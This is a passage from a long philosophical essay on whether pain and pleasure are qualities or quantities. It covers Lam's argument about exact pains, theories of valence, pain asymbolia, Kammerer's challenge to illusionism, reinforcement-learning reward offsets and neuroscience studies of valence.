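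Kim Soland has proposed a candidate for one such quantity. *Pain Intensities* distinguishes the sensory intensity of a pain (roughly, how strong it is) from its affective intensity (how unpleasant it is), and cites an experiment in which hypnosis changed the affective intensity but not the sensory intensity. Sensory intensity can jump even when the stimulus increases steadily, as it does when heat reaches about 42 °C and starts to hurt. Soland suggests that sensory intensity reflects how much of the brain's attention the damage signal takes up, which would explain why distraction makes pain weaker.

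If Soland is right, the patient who says "6" may be combining two amounts in one number, and a drug could halve one amount without changing the other.

### Lam's argument about exact pains

In *Metaphysics of Quantity and the Limit of Phenomenal Concepts*, Derek Lam thinks it is plausible that pain is a quantity. He observes that we can sensibly say that a slap in the face hurts just a bit more than a kitten's bite, whereas childbirth hurts a whole lot more. He concludes that pain comes in fine-grained magnitudes "whether or not we have an established procedure of measurement". His examples don't establish Hölder's axioms because they compare differences only loosely, and von Kries would have denied that these comparisons reflect anything exact. But the rest of Lam's argument requires only that each pain has a precise degree.

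Lam argues that the view that feelings are quantities creates a problem for one physicalist reply to Mary's story, though it might seem that physicalists should welcome the view, since physics already deals in quantities. According to that reply, Mary gains only a new concept, "this red", for a brain state she had already read about. We would think about pain with a similar concept, "this pain".

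Lam's objection starts from the idea that a cause must be no more specific than its effect requires. If he wakes his cat by yelling "Merry Christmas", the cause is the yelling and not those particular words, because "Happy Halloween" would have woken it too. Likewise, a pan burns someone's hand because it is extremely hot, not because it is at one exact temperature. Lam generalises from such cases that an exact magnitude never causes anything except another magnitude. He argues that having a concept is not a magnitude, since a person can have the concepts of 10 kg and 100 kg at once, but nothing can have two degrees of one quantity at once. He concludes that exact magnitudes do not cause concepts.

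Lam then argues that a felt pain is an exact magnitude. Someone with a broken leg is in more than slight pain, in great pain, and in pain to some precise degree, but feels only one pain. Lam identifies the feeling with the precise degree. Physicalists who rely on the concept "this pain" generally hold that it refers to whatever causes us to use it. If the exact degree doesn't cause us to use any concept, "this pain" cannot refer to the feeling, and the physicalist reply to the Mary argument fails.

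Critics could imagine a machine that slaps someone only when they speak at one exact loudness. The loudness, a magnitude, would then cause a slap, which isn't a magnitude. Lam answers that nobody could build a machine that precise, and that his principle is about the actual world. He also describes someone in a bath who thinks "this temperature is hot enough" while the water warms and cools too slightly to feel. If exact temperatures fixed our concepts, he says, that person would be having a series of different thoughts.

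The bath example seems to me to help the physicalist more than it helps Lam. The bather's thought still works if "this temperature" refers to a narrow range, and "this pain" could work in the same way. Lam replies that no one feels a range of pains. But Mary would have been just as surprised by a rose of a very slightly different red, so a concept that covers a narrow range of reds may be enough to explain her surprise. Lam doesn't claim to have refuted physicalism, and he leaves room for physicalists to say that we think about exact feelings with some other kind of concept.

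### Numbers as labels

The label view treats "pain" as a label on a quantity. Many theorists of measurement treat the numbers as the labels. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes describe measurement as a way of recoding observations in a familiar mathematical structure, most often the real numbers. To measure rods, we give each rod a number φ so that

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b, and

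φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

We can compare two rods and join them end to end before we assign numbers to their lengths. The number depends on the unit, so a rod that measures 3 inches also measures 7.62 centimetres. If we apply this to feelings, "6 out of 10" is a label on the patient's pain. A quality realist can therefore reverse the view that qualia are labels on quantities and say that numbers are labels on qualities. Kastrup makes a similar argument when he claims that quantities only describe qualities.

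This reversal doesn't rule out that feelings are quantities. The number assigned to a rod's length is a label, but the length itself is a quantity. In the same way, "6" could be a label for a pain whose intensity is purely a quantity. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, doesn't even accept that the numbers are labels. He holds that measuring is estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit, and that this ratio exists whether or not anyone assigns a number to it. The representational theory does show that a complete table of numbers might not settle what the numbers represent.

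### Kind and amount

A pain may have both an intensity and a quality, since a burn and a cramp might be equally intense and still feel different. A realist about qualia can therefore accept that pain has a measurable intensity and still claim that it also has a quality. Even if one of their laws were exactly right, Fechner and Stevens would have measured only the intensity.

Label theorists can reply that the difference in kind is itself made up of differences in amount. Colours, for example, vary in lightness, saturation and hue. Lightness and saturation run from less to more, but hue is harder to treat as a quantity, because the hues form a circle from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. No hue is greater than another, so hue fails Hölder's requirement of order. But hue could still depend on two quantities that do have an order, one running from green to red and the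 other from blue to yellow, as a compass direction depends on how far someone has walked north and how far east.

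## What makes pains unpleasant and pleasures pleasant?

A warm bath, a good joke and a good meal are all pleasant, but they have no obvious feeling in common. Unpleasant experiences vary just as widely. A burn is sharp and in the skin, while grief has no clear location and can last for years. Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience its valence, and philosophers disagree about what valence consists in.

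### The problem of variety

The philosopher Fred Feldman compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing on a quiet beach with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day, and concludes that the two feel nothing alike. He writes in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert* that "there simply is no such feeling" as pleasure itself. Christine Korsgaard raises the same problem about pain, asking why we count a migraine, a pinch and a bout of nausea all as pains when they are such different sensations.

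Whether pleasures share a feeling matters to the argument from felt contrast. A toothache feels different from the taste of a peach, but two pleasures, such as sunbathing and drinking beer, also feel different from each other. If pleasures share no feeling, a person can notice how the toothache differs from the peach without learning what makes one unpleasant and the other pleasant.

### Something that all pleasures feel like

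The simplest answer is that Feldman is wrong and every pleasant experience does contain the same feeling of pleasure. Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, defends this view and says that hardly anyone had explicitly done so in print before. He replies to Feldman that the feeling would have to come in tiny amounts scattered throughout the experience, each almost too faint to notice on its own, rather than as a separate sensation alongside the taste of the beer, like a tingle. The sunbather and the beer drinker would both have many of these faint feelings, in different patterns. Bramble thinks we get some sense of the pleasant feeling when a lot of it occurs at once, as in an orgasm, and of the unpleasant feeling when we stub a toe.

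On this theory, pleasure and pain differ in quality because the pleasant feeling and the unpleasant feeling are different feelings. There can also be more or less of each.

Bramble can explain why Feldman found nothing that all pleasures have in common, but someone could defend almost any hidden ingredient of experience in the same way. Bramble also relies on Eric Schwitzgebel's evidence that people are bad at introspection. A quality realist who uses the argument from felt contrast can't easily rely on this evidence too, since that argument works only if people are right about what sort of difference they notice.

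The hardest objection for Bramble comes from J. N. Findlay, who argued in 1961 that if pleasure were one more quality, like sweetness, it would be "a gross, empirical accident" that we all seek it. Aliens who felt pleasure and pain but were indifferent to both, and wanted only to see yellow, would seem much odder than people who dislike chocolate. Bramble replies, following Irwin Goldstein, that we seek pleasure because we recognise that it is good, and that the aliens would have to be unable to recognise this. He says there is no explanation of why the pleasant feeling is good and the smell of jasmine is not, and that none is needed.

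Shelly Kagan explains pleasantness without an ingredient that all pleasant experiences share. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp sound very different, but we can still rank them by volume. Volume is not a kind of sound, and nobody can hear it by itself. Kagan suggests that hiking, listening to music and reading philosophy vary in pleasantness in the same way. On his view, pleasantness is a quantity, and a pleasant walk has more of it than a dull one. Volume never falls below zero, so the comparison does not show whether unpleasantness lies on the same dimension as pleasantness.

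Bramble objects that a tune disappears when someone turns the volume down to nothing, whereas a person who gets bored in the park still has the experience of sitting there after the pleasure has gone. This is a good objection to the comparison with volume, but it doesn't rule out other dimensions, such as saturation, since a colour photograph can lose all its saturation and still be visible in grey.

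Roger Crisp compares pleasantness to colour. Red and blue are both colours, though nothing about red is bluish, and Crisp thinks that enjoyable experiences likewise all feel good in their different ways. Feeling good would then be a general quality with many specific forms. Bramble replies that experiences of colour are alike only in being visual, whereas pleasures can come through any of the senses or through none. But being visual is itself a way in which experiences feel alike, and nobody can isolate it as an ingredient of seeing red. If Bramble accepts this kind of likeness for vision, he needs another reason to reject it for pleasure. The weakness of Crisp's view is that it explains so little. Aaron Smuts, who holds a similar view, admits this when he writes, "To feel good is…well, to feel good".

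### Liking and wanting

Attitude theorists accept that a bath, a joke and a meal feel nothing alike. They hold that these experiences are alike in that the person having them likes or wants them. Richard Brandt proposed that a pleasure is an experience that someone wants to continue. David Perry objected that a person can enjoy the scent of flowers while walking past a garden without wanting to linger. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2007) defends the idea that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be feeling it. The person must want the sensation while feeling it, and for its own sake, since someone might want a strange sensation only because it is interesting. Feldman appeals instead to the attitude of taking pleasure in something, which he does not regard as a sensation.

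On these theories, whether a sensation is pleasant or unpleasant depends on its relation to the person's desires. A bath could feel exactly as it did before but no longer be pleasant, because the bather had stopped wanting the sensation. Chase, the coffee taster in Dennett's story, describes a change of this kind when he says the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes it.

One objection is that attitude theorists reverse the order of explanation. Bramble argues in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being* that we seem to want a pleasant sensation because it is pleasant. He also asks which part of euphoria is supposed to be the neutral sensation that the person then likes. Heathwood himself admits it can seem incredible that the feeling of stepping barefoot on a tack is painful only because of an attitude towards it.

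Experiences that people don't notice are the hardest cases for attitude theorists. Daniel Haybron describes living with a whining refrigerator until you no longer hear it. When the compressor stops, you notice the welcome silence, then a headache, and realise how obnoxious the noise had been. You can't dislike an experience you are completely unaware of, so if the noise was unpleasant all along, it was unpleasant while you had no attitude towards it.

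An attitude theorist could say that an experience is unpleasant if the person *would* dislike it on becoming fully aware of it. Bramble answers that awareness can change the experience. For example, a tennis player absorbed in a match may enjoy it partly because she isn't thinking about how it feels. In *Unknown pleasures* (2019), he rejects later replies by Heathwood and Feldman. But his objection requires the noise to have been unpleasant before it stopped, and the person who heard it judged it only afterwards. That person might have felt relief at the silence without having suffered earlier.

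A label theorist might welcome the attitude view, which needs no special quality of pleasantness, if wanting a sensation is a disposition to seek it. The view then needs only relations. But if wanting has a feel of its own, the view still needs a quality, which belongs to the desire rather than the sensation.

### Pain as an evaluation or a command

Evaluativists explain the unpleasantness of pain by what the pain represents. In *Pains that Don't Hurt*, Bain (2014) argues that an unpleasant pain represents part of the body as damaged or under threat, and represents that damage or threat as bad. On this view too, the contrast between pains and pleasures is relational, because they differ in what they represent and not in some bare sensation. The obvious objection is that a dentist can look at an X-ray of her own tooth and believe that it is in a bad state without feeling pain. Evaluativists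 answer that pain represents damage in the way perception does, not in the way belief does.

Mitchell (2024), in *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, thinks this answer is incomplete. A person can look at a garden without reacting to it, but a migraine involves a reaction as well as an impression that something is bad behind one eye. Mitchell therefore adds a felt aversion, which he treats as part of the pain rather than a later response to it. The aversion seizes attention and usually prepares the body to act. It differs from wanting the pain to stop, since a listener can find a speech repugnant without wanting the speaker to stop talking.

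Mitchell also replaces plain badness with more specific features. A standard medical questionnaire about pain includes words such as "nagging" and "unbearable", but not "bad". According to Mitchell, a migraine seems agonising *because* it is an intense stabbing behind the eye, so the sensation and the evaluation are closely connected. He suggests that an itch, by contrast, is bad mainly because of its effects, such as distraction. Intense hunger is a problem for this view, because its awfulness seems to come from the gnawing sensation in the stomach. He responds by counting intense hunger as a pain.

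In Mitchell's account, the aversion is both a relation to a bodily disturbance and a felt part of the pain. A quality realist can call this aversion a quality, while a label theorist can say it consists of captured attention and tense muscles. Mitchell limits his account to bodily pain, so it does not explain what a burn shares with grief.

Imperativists, such as Colin Klein, think that a pain is a command to protect part of the body. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind 2023) gives the example of a command to keep weight off an ankle, which has lower priority than starvation but higher priority than feeling peckish. Priority comes in degrees, so the view leaves room for quantity, but a state counts as pain because of what it commands. Ordinary commands don't hurt, however. Klein responds by separating pain from suffering, which he takes to be a negative response to the command.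 He therefore needs another account of unpleasantness, and Mitchell notes that Klein explains it as a second command about the first.

### Patients who say it hurts but do not mind

Patients with pain asymbolia seem to feel pain and remain indifferent to it, which should be impossible if pain is a command or something that people necessarily dislike. One patient told Erwin Stengel and a colleague that a stimulus hurt a bit "but it doesn't bother me". Stengel and Paul Schilder described the condition in 1928, and only about 30 cases have been reported, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*.

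The most careful study, *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), examined six patients with damage to one side of the brain, five from a stroke and one from an injury. The researchers pricked and pinched the patients, squeezed their Achilles tendons and pretended to punch them. None pulled away or grimaced, and some laughed. Yet the patients' hearts sped up and they sweated as usual.

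Three of the six also took a pain threshold test. On average they first called the stimulus painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. The gap between the levels they called painful and intolerable was over 600 per cent greater than in the comparison group. They could therefore recognise roughly when a stimulus became painful, but they tolerated much stronger stimulation.

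In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek argues that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, and that patients with pain asymbolia keep only the sensory part. He calls the result "pain without painfulness". If he is right, the pain of a toothache has more than one part, even though it seems like one simple quality to the person who has it.

Bain points out that Grahek's reading does not explain everything the patients did. One patient recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did not get out of the way. Others put their fingers in flames or ignored warnings that someone was about to hurt them. People who cannot feel pain at all still try to avoid injury, so the loss of painfulness alone can't account for this behaviour.

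In *What pain asymbolia really shows*, Klein argues that people with pain asymbolia have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. They still receive pain's command, but they respond like a passer-by who hears a police officer's order to stop and thinks it is meant for someone else. Klein concludes that the condition shows how a person's relationship to pain can break down, rather than what pain consists of.

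Bain accepts that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but uses this to explain why their pain has changed. He argues that without this care, their experience no longer represents damage as bad, so it is no longer unpleasant. This would explain both why they ignore the lorry and why they don't wince. Mitchell doubts that the loss of care is the right explanation, because some stroke patients who feel that a hand is not their own still wince and complain when someone hurts it. His objection works only if caring about a hand in the relevant way requires feeling that it is yours. He proposes instead that asymbolic patients lack felt aversion because brain damage has disrupted many of the attitudes and skills that people normally bring to pain.

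All of these readings assume that the patients feel pain, which Griffith and Kind challenge by going back to the original reports. When Schilder and Stengel pricked a patient's hand and asked whether it had hurt, she said that it did but that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. The question was leading, and she put the pain in the wrong place. In a 1948 study, two patients repeatedly said that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or producing speech, which makes their descriptions hard to interpret.

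Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, accept that the cases are rare and the reports ambiguous, but answer that some patients had no language problem and did describe pain, and that doctors may have misclassified those who never reported any. One well-documented patient would show that pain can occur without being unpleasant. They also mention people on morphine, who often say for a while that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Such reports are more common, but they come from heavily drugged people.

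The location in the brain is also uncertain. Berthier and colleagues' patients had damage in and around the insula, a region folded deep within the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who still felt the emotional aspect of pain despite extensive damage to both the left and right insula. It also notes that nobody has replicated the 1988 finding.

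Given the evidence, it is reasonable to think, though not certain, that pain can occur with little or no unpleasantness. But the evidence doesn't show what the patients have lost. Bramble can say that they lack the unpleasant feeling, Heathwood that they no longer want the sensation to stop, and Bain that they no longer experience damage as bad. Their indifference is equally consistent with a missing quality and a missing relation.

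### Whether pain is bad because of how it feels

Someone with a severe burn doesn't need a moral theory to know that the pain is bad. Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), argues that we should take this appearance at face value. A person in agony seems to have a reason to want it to end, and the reason does not seem to depend on whose agony it is. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She holds that badness is part of how unpleasant experiences feel, and that we get our idea of badness from having them. Realists can put the argument in three steps:

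1. A person in agony can know that it is bad by feeling it.
2. This knowledge does not depend on what the agony causes or on what anyone thinks of it.
3. So the agony is bad because of how it feels.

David Sobel argues against the second step. He compares the claim that some sensations are worth having, whatever we think of them, to the claim that chocolate ice cream is intrinsically better than strawberry, a kind of claim people usually make only as a joke. He thinks pleasure seems a better candidate for intrinsic value mainly because nearly everyone likes it. If he is right, the person in agony is aware of hating the sensation, and the sensation would not be bad without the hatred.

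Bramble replies with a thought experiment about a creature that can't experience friendship, love, learning or art. It has many experiences of blue, and likes them as much as we like those other things. Bramble thinks this creature is deeply unfortunate despite liking its experiences so much, so we must value our best experiences for what they are like. But readers who pity the creature may be imagining how bored they would be by so much blue, and the creature isn't bored.

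Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that the feeling is a quality rather than a quantity. People can know a quantity by feel, as a parent does when testing a baby's bath with an elbow. Someone who thinks agony is a pattern of magnitudes can accept that it is bad because of how it feels, and add that how it feels is that pattern. The argument is a bigger problem for illusionists.

### Kammerer's challenge

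In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness*, Kammerer, an illusionist, asks how people who deny felt qualities can explain why suffering matters. He describes Piotr, who is in agony every night and then forgets it. The story is meant to show that felt pain would be bad in itself, since it leaves out most of the other things that might make Piotr's pain bad, such as lasting trauma. An illusionist can agree that felt pain would be bad in itself without believing that it exists.

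Illusionists then have three options. If they hold that only felt qualities could make anything good or bad, they must conclude that nothing is good or bad, since they think no felt qualities exist. If they hold that felt qualities would matter but other things matter too, they can say that actual pain is bad, though probably less bad than people suppose, and that the same is true of torture and factory farming. They can avoid this consequence by denying that felt qualities would matter at all, but they must then explain why Piotr's pain seems bad because of how it feels.

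The second and third options both require an account of what makes actual pain bad. Kammerer thinks the most promising account is that pain is bad because the person in pain dislikes it and has a frustrated desire for it to stop. Piotr's zombie twin has the same dislike and desire, but they feel like nothing. The twin's condition seems somewhat bad to Kammerer, but less bad than Piotr's. He concludes that people who find the account convincing are probably imagining a dislike that feels like something.

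Doctors give anaesthetics for surgery to prevent conscious pain, and hardly anyone worries about damage signals that continue in the unconscious patient's brain. If frustrated desires make pain bad, illusionists also need to explain why frustrating a conscious desire matters so much more than frustrating an unconscious one.

Illusionists also have to explain how we know that pain is bad. A realist such as William Seager can say that a conscious state "directly reveals" its value to the person who has it. Illusionists can't easily rely on introspection for this knowledge, because they think it systematically misrepresents our inner states. Kammerer is drawn to the idea that we learn pain is bad through empathy with others, but he isn't sure this explanation can work, partly because people can feel empathy for inanimate objects.

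Luke Muehlhauser suggests a simpler reply, which Kammerer quotes. Muehlhauser recalls spraining an ankle while playing soccer and noticing nothing for about five seconds before the pain arrived. He then hoped that "whatever this is", nothing like it happens to fish. That hope is about the state itself, whatever its nature turns out to be, so he could keep it after becoming an illusionist. Muehlhauser offers this only as a description of one of his intuitions. People care about many other things in the same way. For example, a parent can want a child's fever to go down without knowing what a fever is. But this reply doesn't answer someone who cares about pain specifically because of its felt quality and then becomes convinced that no such quality exists.

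Illusionists can also say that the judgement about Piotr comes from the illusion itself. We know that our own pain is bad, we can't help believing that it has a felt quality, and so we attribute the badness to that quality. Kammerer considers this the most attractive reply for anyone who denies that felt qualities would matter. But committed illusionists should then stop finding Piotr's condition worse than his twin's, and Kammerer still finds it worse. He prefers to accept that pain is somewhat less bad than people think.

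He does not treat the challenge as a refutation of illusionism. People may want to reject a theory on which agony matters less, but this implication counts against the theory's truth only if they have independent grounds for their belief about how much agony matters. If that belief comes from introspection, an illusionist will doubt it for the same reason they doubt any other report of a felt quality.

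## Can a single scale from negative to positive account for pain and pleasure?

The simplest view on which feelings are quantities places pain and pleasure on a single scale. Every experience has a valence, v, which is positive if the experience is pleasant and negative if it is unpleasant. A toothache might have a valence of −6 and the taste of a peach a valence of 3. Bank balances work in the same way, since a single number can describe an account with £50 in it or one that is £50 overdrawn, even though the owners are in very different positions.

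The single-scale view offers an answer to the argument from felt contrast. An overdraft is a debt, not a small amount of savings, so two things on one scale can differ in more than amount. But a minus sign doesn't always mark such a difference. Nothing special happens to dry air at 0 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale comes from the freezing point of water. The zero of a bank account matters because the bank pays interest on one side of it and charges interest on the other. Anyone who thinks that pain and pleasure differ in sign needs to identify a similar change at the zero between them.

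### Subtracting 4 from every reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns which actions bring it the most reward. The reward at each step is a single number, which can be positive or negative. This is close to a working model of a single scale for pain and pleasure, and the program's designers can put zero anywhere on it.

Suppose an agent discounts the future by 0.9 per step, so that the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for 0.9 of its size, the one after that for 0.81, and so on. If the agent never stops, a reward of r at every step has a total value of

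r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r

A course of action that brings a reward of 1 at every step is therefore worth 10, and one that brings 3 is worth 30, so the agent prefers the second. If we subtract 4 from every reward, the rewards become −3 and −1 and the values become −30 and −10. The agent still prefers the second and behaves exactly as before, even though all its rewards are now negative instead of positive.

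Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set the general result as an exercise in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value, where γ is the discount rate, so the differences between values stay the same. In the next exercise they ask what happens if the task can end. Suppose our agent can stop at any time and receive nothing more:

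| | Reward of 1 per step | Reward of 3 per step | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| After subtracting 4 from each reward | −30 | −10 | 0 |

At first the agent carries on, because 30 is better than 0. After the subtraction it stops at once, because 0 is better than −10. The sign matters here only because the subtraction lowered the value of carrying on but not the value of stopping. If we had also subtracted 4 for every step after the agent stopped, stopping would have been worth −40 and the agent would have carried on.

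Engineers often train a program to escape a maze by giving it −1 for every step it takes. If they added 2 to each reward, the program would gain 1 per step and do best by never leaving. In other tasks, the choice of sign makes little difference. Sutton and Barto describe a program that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Its designer can give it 1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or 0 for those steps and −1 when the pole falls. Either way, the program does best by balancing the pole for as long as possible, so its aim doesn't show whether it is pursuing something good or avoiding something bad.

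For an agent that can stop, zero on the scale is the point at which carrying on is no better than stopping. This is a poor model of the boundary between pain and pleasure. Few people with toothache want to die, and a person who knew the exact date of their death and could not change it would still find that having a toothache felt different from eating a peach.

Work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan suggests basing the zero on reward over time instead. If an animal gains an average of 2 units of reward a minute, it forgoes 2 units for each minute it delays, so it should hurry. If its average is zero or negative, it has no reason to hurry. The sign of the average could therefore affect how energetically an animal behaves even when it can't stop altogether. But an average over many minutes doesn't explain what makes a particular pain unpleasant.

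### Why a robot might need pain

In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik considers whether reinforcement-learning programs deserve moral concern. He returns to the scale's arbitrary zero in *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, published on Reducing Suffering, where he asks why animals aren't motivated only by greater and lesser degrees of bliss.

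The computer scientist Len Schubert imagines building a robot that learns only through pleasure. If the robot enjoys looking after an injured leg, it will try to injure its leg. If it enjoys narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. The designer could instead raise every feeling by the same amount, so that even a badly injured robot felt slightly good. But if its behaviour stayed the same, the robot would still yell for help, and Schubert doubts that its pain would be gone.

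Tomasik agrees. He thinks feelings depend on what a system does, so for him relabelling −6 as 4 doesn't change how the robot feels. He gives a similar example with headaches. We might score a severe headache as −6, a mild one as −2, no headache as −1 and pleasant music as 0, which would make music merely the least painful of the four. We could also score them as 1,042, 1,046, 1,047 and 1,048. Both sets fit a person's choices, because choices alone give an interval scale, on which the zero is arbitrary. Yet people treat severe pain and intense pleasure as opposite in sign.

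One possible explanation is that people, unlike simple agents, are often content to leave things as they are. Pleasure might then be a state in which things are good enough, and pain a state in which something needs to change. Tomasik sees a difficulty with this, because a patient having a slightly painful dental cleaning keeps still, just as a contented diner keeps eating. He suggests that the patient, unlike the diner, has a suppressed wish for the situation to change.

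The explanation Tomasik finds most plausible for the contrast between pleasure and pain depends on how neurons fire. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, whereas a computer can store a negative number. If one group of neurons represented the whole scale, it might have to fire 50 times a second in neutral moments so that lower rates could represent pain and higher rates pleasure. Two separate groups, one for pleasure and one for pain, could both fire very little most of the time, which would save energy. Tomasik conjectures that "pleasure" and "pain" are our labels for these two systems, though he describes the idea as speculative. If he is right, the contrast would be an accident of biology that an artificial mind need not share.

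### Whether reported feelings lie on one dimension

Psychologists have tested the single scale by asking people how good and how bad they feel. If good and bad feelings are opposite ends of one dimension, we might expect a correlation of −1 between the answers. From the 1950s onwards, researchers often found correlations much closer to zero, and many concluded that pleasant and unpleasant feelings vary independently.

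Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, replied that a single dimension doesn't always predict a correlation of −1. Suppose each person's true feeling is a number v, and that these numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. One question asks how pleasant people feel, starting from "not at all", and another asks how unpleasant they feel. Everyone whose v is negative gives the same answer of 0 to the first question, however bad they feel, and everyone whose v is positive gives 0 to the second. Since one of the two answers is always 0, so is their product. Each answer has an average of about 0.399 and a variance of about 0.341, so the correlation is

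(0 − 0.399²) / 0.341 ≈ −0.467

*The Phoenix of Bipolarity* (1999), a reply to critics, gives this figure for one type of response format. Measurement error pushes the observed correlation even closer to zero. A result of −0.4 might therefore look like evidence for two loosely related dimensions when there is only one.

The choice of words on a questionnaire can also make pleasant and unpleasant feelings look independent. David Watson and Auke Tellegen's well-known scales of "positive affect" and "negative affect" covered only energetic feelings, such as enthusiasm and nervousness, and left out serenity and gloom. If x is how pleasant a feeling is and y is how energetic it is, the scales measure x + y and −x + y. When x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the two sums have zero correlation, even though x is a single scale from negative to positive. Watson and Tellegen accepted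 in 1999 that people's reports contain a dimension running from pleasant to unpleasant. Feldman Barrett and Russell had proposed a similar reconciliation in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect* (1998).

A former researcher in the field remembers less agreement than this suggests, writing in Replication Index's *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (2023) that by the 1990s most researchers accepted a two-dimensional space of feelings but still disagreed about which two dimensions were basic. Statistics alone can't easily settle that, because x and y describe the same space as x + y and −x + y, just as two map grids set at an angle to each other can describe the same town. Russell and Carroll don't claim that either pair matches a mechanism in the brain.

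### Feeling good and bad at once

In *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space* (1994), John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued that the mind evaluates things as good and as bad through two partly separate processes. One usually rises as the other falls, but both can rise together, or one can change alone. When little is happening, the positive process is slightly stronger, which encourages animals to explore, but the negative process grows faster as events become more extreme.

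Cacioppo and Berntson drew on Neal Miller's experiments from the 1940s, in which hungry rats ran towards food in a place where they had also received shocks. The rats often stopped part of the way there. If attraction and aversion each have a strength of 5, the rat's value on a signed scale is 5 − 5 = 0, the same as for a rat with no interest in the food and no fear of it. The two rats are in different conditions, but a single signed number can't distinguish them. Cacioppo and Berntson thought that an animal's actions tend to lie on one dimension, because it can't approach and retreat at the same time, but that the processes behind those actions may lie on more than one.

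*Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* (2001), by Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo, reports a survey of people at a cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses jokes to shield his son from the horror of a concentration camp. About 10 per cent of those asked before the film said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44 per cent of those asked afterwards. The paper reports a similar increase among students moving out of their dormitories or graduating.

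A defender of the single scale can say that the audience switched quickly between happiness and sadness and then reported both. In a later experiment, Larsen and McGraw asked people to hold down one button whenever they felt happy and another whenever they felt sad, and some held down both at once during a bittersweet scene. This makes switching less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people may be slow to release a button. Happiness and sadness also may not be exact opposites. A sad song can be pleasant, so a person who feels both happy and sad may still have only one overall valence.

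### Chilli and chocolate in a scanner

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, compared pain and pleasure in the same people. They scanned the brains of 58 volunteers while feeding fluids into their mouths through a tube. In one session the fluid contained capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, and in another it was chocolate. During each 14.5-minute session, the volunteers continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

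The team examined 48 brain regions and found seven in which the pattern of activity predicted ratings of both pain and pleasure. These included parts of the prefrontal cortex, the insula and the amygdala. The team then used all seven regions to build two models. One predicted valence, the rating with its sign, and the other predicted intensity, the rating without its sign, so ratings of −6 and 6 had opposite valences but the same intensity. The two models relied on mostly different spots within the same regions.

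Both models also predicted ratings in a second group of 62 people, but only weakly. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.16 for intensity and 0.10 for valence. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings. On the simpler task of telling whether someone in the first group was tasting capsaicin or chocolate, the team used brain patterns to identify the right one 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effects were small to medium.

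The study is some evidence that the brain tracks a signed quantity common to pain and pleasure, but it doesn't show that there is only one quantity. If separate systems represent pleasure with strength P and pain with strength N, then P − N behaves like valence and P + N like intensity, so a scanner could find both. The volunteers also gave a single signed rating at each moment, so they couldn't report feeling good and bad at once.

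*Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations on Pain*, a 2025 experiment, also supports parts of this account. People received painful heat, salty water or sugar water after a cue that led them to expect something strong or weak. The cues changed how intense and how pleasant the stimuli seemed, but the left insula mediated the effect on intensity, while the thalamus mediated the effect on pleasantness. The experiment found little evidence that these effects depended on whether the stimulus was painful or sweet.

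The amygdala seems to carry information about the whole range from unpleasant to pleasant. *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* reports that patterns of amygdala activity were more alike for foods that people found similarly pleasant, as we would expect if pleasantness were represented on a single scale. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* found that odour-sensitive neurons in the amygdala responded more strongly to smells that people liked than to smells they disliked. Firing rates cannot be negative, but a rate that rises with liking could in principle represent a scale from negative to positive, with low rates representing the negative end.

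### Mice that recognise sweetness but do not seek it

The taste of a peach differs from a toothache in sensory quality as well as pleasantness. Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*, separated the two in mice, at least as far as behaviour can show. They built on experiments in which Peng and colleagues used a laser to activate the sweet and bitter fields of the taste cortex.

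Neurons from the sweet field ended mainly in one part of the amygdala, and neurons from the bitter field mainly in another. When a laser activated the endings of the sweet neurons there, mice drinking plain water licked much more. Activating the endings of the bitter neurons made mice almost stop. The laser could even override a real taste, making mice avoid a sweet solution or drink a bitter one.

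The team then silenced the amygdala with drugs. Activating the sweet field in the cortex no longer made the mice lick more, and activating the bitter field no longer deterred them. When the mice tasted real sweet and bitter substances, their preference for sweet and aversion to bitter were much weaker, though a little of each remained, probably because of brainstem reflexes.

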